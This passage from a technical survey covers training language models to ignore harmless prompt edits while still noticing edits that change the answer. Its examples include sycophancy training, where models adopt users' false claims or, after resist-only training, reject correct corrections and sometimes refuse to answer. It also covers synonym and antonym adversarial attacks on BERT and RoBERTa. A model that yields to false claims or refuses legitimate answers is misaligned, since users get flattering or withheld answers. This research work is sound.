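| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist-only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

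Resist-only training taught the models to reject corrections in general, although each example was right on its own, since a model should keep a correct answer under pressure. The largest model did not even become better at keeping correct answers, partly because it sometimes refused to answer, and its results varied widely between runs. This training compares better and worse replies within a conversation instead of responses to equivalent prompts, so it is not quite invariance training. But like the training pairs of Han and colleagues, in which every user's opinion supports a wrong answer, it has no examples where the user is right.

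Balanced training closed most of that gap, with a modest loss of resistance to false claims. On a separate test, the 70B model adopted false claims 60.8% of the time before training, 15.1% after resist-only training and 22.7% after balanced training. The probabilities the 8B model assigned to the two competing answers were enough to predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch. This behavior is close to the earlier advice to give a user's opinion more weight when the model is unsure. The training method needs questions with known answers, so it would be hard to apply to requests for advice.

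Models can also overlook important edits without any invariance training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six leading models of mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, edited versions of 50 LeetCode programming problems. They ran the models' code on the tests for the original problems. When they deleted 90% of the prompt, 85% of the solutions still passed, about as many as with the full text. (The deletion may have been less drastic, because the paper also describes ten steps that each remove 10% of the remaining words, which would leave about 35% of them.) When they also replaced the descriptive function name with a neutral one, the pass rate fell to 65%.

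In another test, Ismailov and Asanova changed one pivotal word at a time, such as "max" to "min". They counted a solution as adapted to the new task if it failed the original tests, and only 54% did. Broken code also fails those tests, so the true rate of adaptation may be lower. But a function still named for the maximum contradicts a prompt that asks for the minimum, and a model could reasonably follow either. With a neutral function name, the rate rose to 66%.

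Memorization could explain much of this. LeetCode's problems are public, and a model that recognizes one from its function name can reproduce the usual solution without using the rest of the problem. The results are therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar requests. But they suggest that some of the insensitivity may exist before invariance training, so a designer should measure how the model responds to answer-changing edits both before and after it.

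### Choosing controls of the same form

Dong and Qin recommend controls that resemble the edits used in training. For prompts, that could mean the following:

| Edit that training treats as harmless | Control of the same form | Control that could miss the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an irrelevant paragraph | Adding a paragraph that changes the answer | Changing a number in the question |
| Replacing a word with a synonym | Replacing the same word with one that changes the task | Adding a new instruction at the end |
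| Reordering independent steps | Reordering steps that depend on each other | Deleting a step |
| Adding a user's wrong suggestion | Adding a user's correct suggestion | Asking a different question |

Suppose the training adds irrelevant paragraphs to arithmetic problems. A model that has learned to skip the last paragraph will still notice a changed number in the first one. It fails only when the last paragraph contains information needed for the answer, such as "Half of the tickets were later refunded."

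The controls and the equivalent variants should also involve edits of about the same size. If the controls rewrite whole sentences while the equivalent variants change one word, a model can pass both tests by reacting only to large changes. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) avoids this by comparing paraphrases with edits such as changing "hunting" to "sleeping" in a request about the behavior of domestic cats. Its method for describing a model's internal states separated the two kinds of edit on average, but less well when the edit swapped one named thing for another.

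A model can change its response and still be wrong, so the score should require the new correct answer where there is one. The controls need the same checks as the variants, because if an edit hasn't changed the correct answer, a model that rightly ignores it will appear to have failed.

Detecting small losses takes many controls. With 200 controls, a response rate near 90% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a drop as large as Dong and Qin's would be obvious, but a 3-point drop could be due to chance. Using the same controls before and after training makes small losses easier to detect. On the same 1,000 two-road attachments, the ordinary model responded and an invariance-trained one did not in 179 to 354 cases, while the reverse happened in 6 to 16.

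### Training on contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two similar inputs that need different answers. Chen, Ji and Evans used such pairs to repair the damage they had found. Let $x$ be the original text with label $y$, $x_s$ a version with synonyms and $x_a$ a version with an antonym. Let $d$ be the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their method, Balanced Adversarial Training, has two forms:

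$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\alpha\,d(x,x_s)+\beta\max\big(0,\;m-d(x,x_a)\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big).$$

Both forms pull the synonym version toward the original and push the antonym version away, with strengths set by the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\lambda$. The pairwise form handles the two distances separately, while the triplet form requires the antonym version to be farther from the original than the synonym version by a margin $m$. Suppose the distances are 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.3 for the antonym version. With $m=0.1$, the triplet term is zero and does not move either version. With $m=1$, which worked best, the term is 0.8 and training keeps pushing the two versions apart.

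The table compares ordinary training, training on synonyms alone and the triplet form. Lower numbers are better.

| Model and task | Attack | Ordinary | Synonyms only | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MNLI | Synonym | 36.6% | 10.6% | 25.7% |
| | Antonym | 57.5% | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | Synonym | 30.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| | Antonym | 55.9% | 67.2% | 33.0% |
| BERT, duplicate questions | Synonym | 21.2% | 4.8% | 15.7% |
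| | Antonym | 44.9% | 50.1% | 16.2% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | Synonym | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.9% |
| | Antonym | 40.5% | 46.1% | 13.0% |

The contrast pairs made antonym attacks much less successful, and accuracy on the original texts barely changed. But they removed more than half of the protection against synonyms. For RoBERTa on MNLI, synonym training alone cut successful attacks by 21 points, while the triplet form cut them by only 3.

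The method also never gives the model the right label for the antonym version. On MNLI, a model that changes its answer from "follows" to "neither" when the right answer is "contradicts" counts as having resisted the attack. Because the antonyms in training and testing were made with similar substitutions, the results don't show whether the model would notice a changed number or a missing condition. Supplying the correct answer to each contrast prompt would address the first problem, but someone would have to write or compute those answers.

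Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, apply a similar idea to instructions. Their method, CoIN, takes an instruction together with an input and its answer. It pulls the internal representation toward that of the same example with a paraphrased instruction, and pushes it away from examples with the same instruction but a different input and answer. Let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity to the paraphrased example and $s_j^-$ the similarity to the $j$-th contrasting one. The contrastive loss is

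$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}},$$

where $\tau=0.05$ makes the loss sensitive to small differences. With one contrasting example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a loss of 0.13, while two equal similarities give 0.69. The full objective adds this to the ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$ for producing the right answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}+\min\!\left(\lambda,\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}}}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} .$$

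Each update treats the ratio as a constant. The paper prints "max" in place of "min", but it describes $\lambda$ as an upper limit on the weight, which requires "min". A $\lambda$ of 1,000 worked best, and much larger values lowered accuracy sharply.

CoIN raised the average accuracy of Alpaca, a 2023 model, by 2.5 points over ordinary training on the same data when tested on new wordings of ten familiar tasks. The largest gain, 4.4 points, came on instructions with replaced words. But CoIN's contrasting examples keep the same instruction, so it never trains a model to distinguish "oldest first" from "newest first". Yan and colleagues did not test whether the trained model still distinguishes such instructions.

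A retest by Sadrieh and Štefánik found another weakness in CoIN, which separated contrasting examples far more than other methods only at the answer. There, CoIN scored at least 0.74 on their measure, while the other methods scored at most 0.063. At the end of the prompt, before the answer, CoIN's advantage was at most 0.03 on the Qwen models, and on the Llama models it did worse than the best simple methods. The contrasting examples have different answers, so a model can tell them apart by the answer without getting better at reading the prompt. Computing the contrastive loss before the answer might avoid this shortcut. Plain training on many templates usually matched CoIN in this comparison, although Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's contrastive settings.

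### Different losses for different kinds of pair

Instead of forcing every pair into one set, a designer can give each kind its own loss. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, do this for reward models, which score responses during training. A language model rewrites a response to make it better or worse in one respect, such as accuracy, and the reward model must prefer the better version. For other pairs, it must give both responses the same score. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\sigma(\Delta)=1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, the losses are

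$$\ell_{\text{prefer}}=-\log\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \ell_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

Compared with equal scores, a difference of 2 in the right direction lowers the first loss from 0.69 to 0.13. The tie loss is lowest for equal scores, at 0.69, and a difference of 2 raises it to 1.13.

Srivastava and colleagues make tied pairs by taking two responses to one question and attaching both to an unrelated question, which neither answers. The two responses should then get the same score, even if they differ in length or style. This avoids paraphrases, which may accidentally change the content. Treating the responses as tied is still a judgment, because a rude irrelevant reply could be worse than a polite one.

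In one configuration, the procedure raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, to 87.8%, compared with 82.5% for an earlier method and 81.2% for ordinary training. Adding any of the tested kinds of tied pair worked better than using quality-changing pairs alone, which suggests that both losses contribute. But in five of six configurations, accuracy on easy chat questions was 0.8 to 2.2 points lower than with the earlier method. The procedure also keeps the generated pairs that are difficult for a baseline reward model. Like selecting variants that change a model's answer, this probably raises the share of mislabeled pairs.

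This evidence concerns variants of responses, so it only indirectly supports using the same design for prompts. With prompts, a designer could apply the invariance penalty to equivalent variants, give answer-changing variants their own targets, and leave doubtful ones out of both. Demir and colleagues did something similar with prompts about race and gender, with mixed results.

Dong and Qin suggest adding attachments that change the answer to the training data, but they did not try this, and they leave open whether the model would then notice other kinds of change. A designer who trains on one kind of control should therefore keep another kind for testing. For example, if training includes added paragraphs that correct a number, the test could use ones that cancel a condition.
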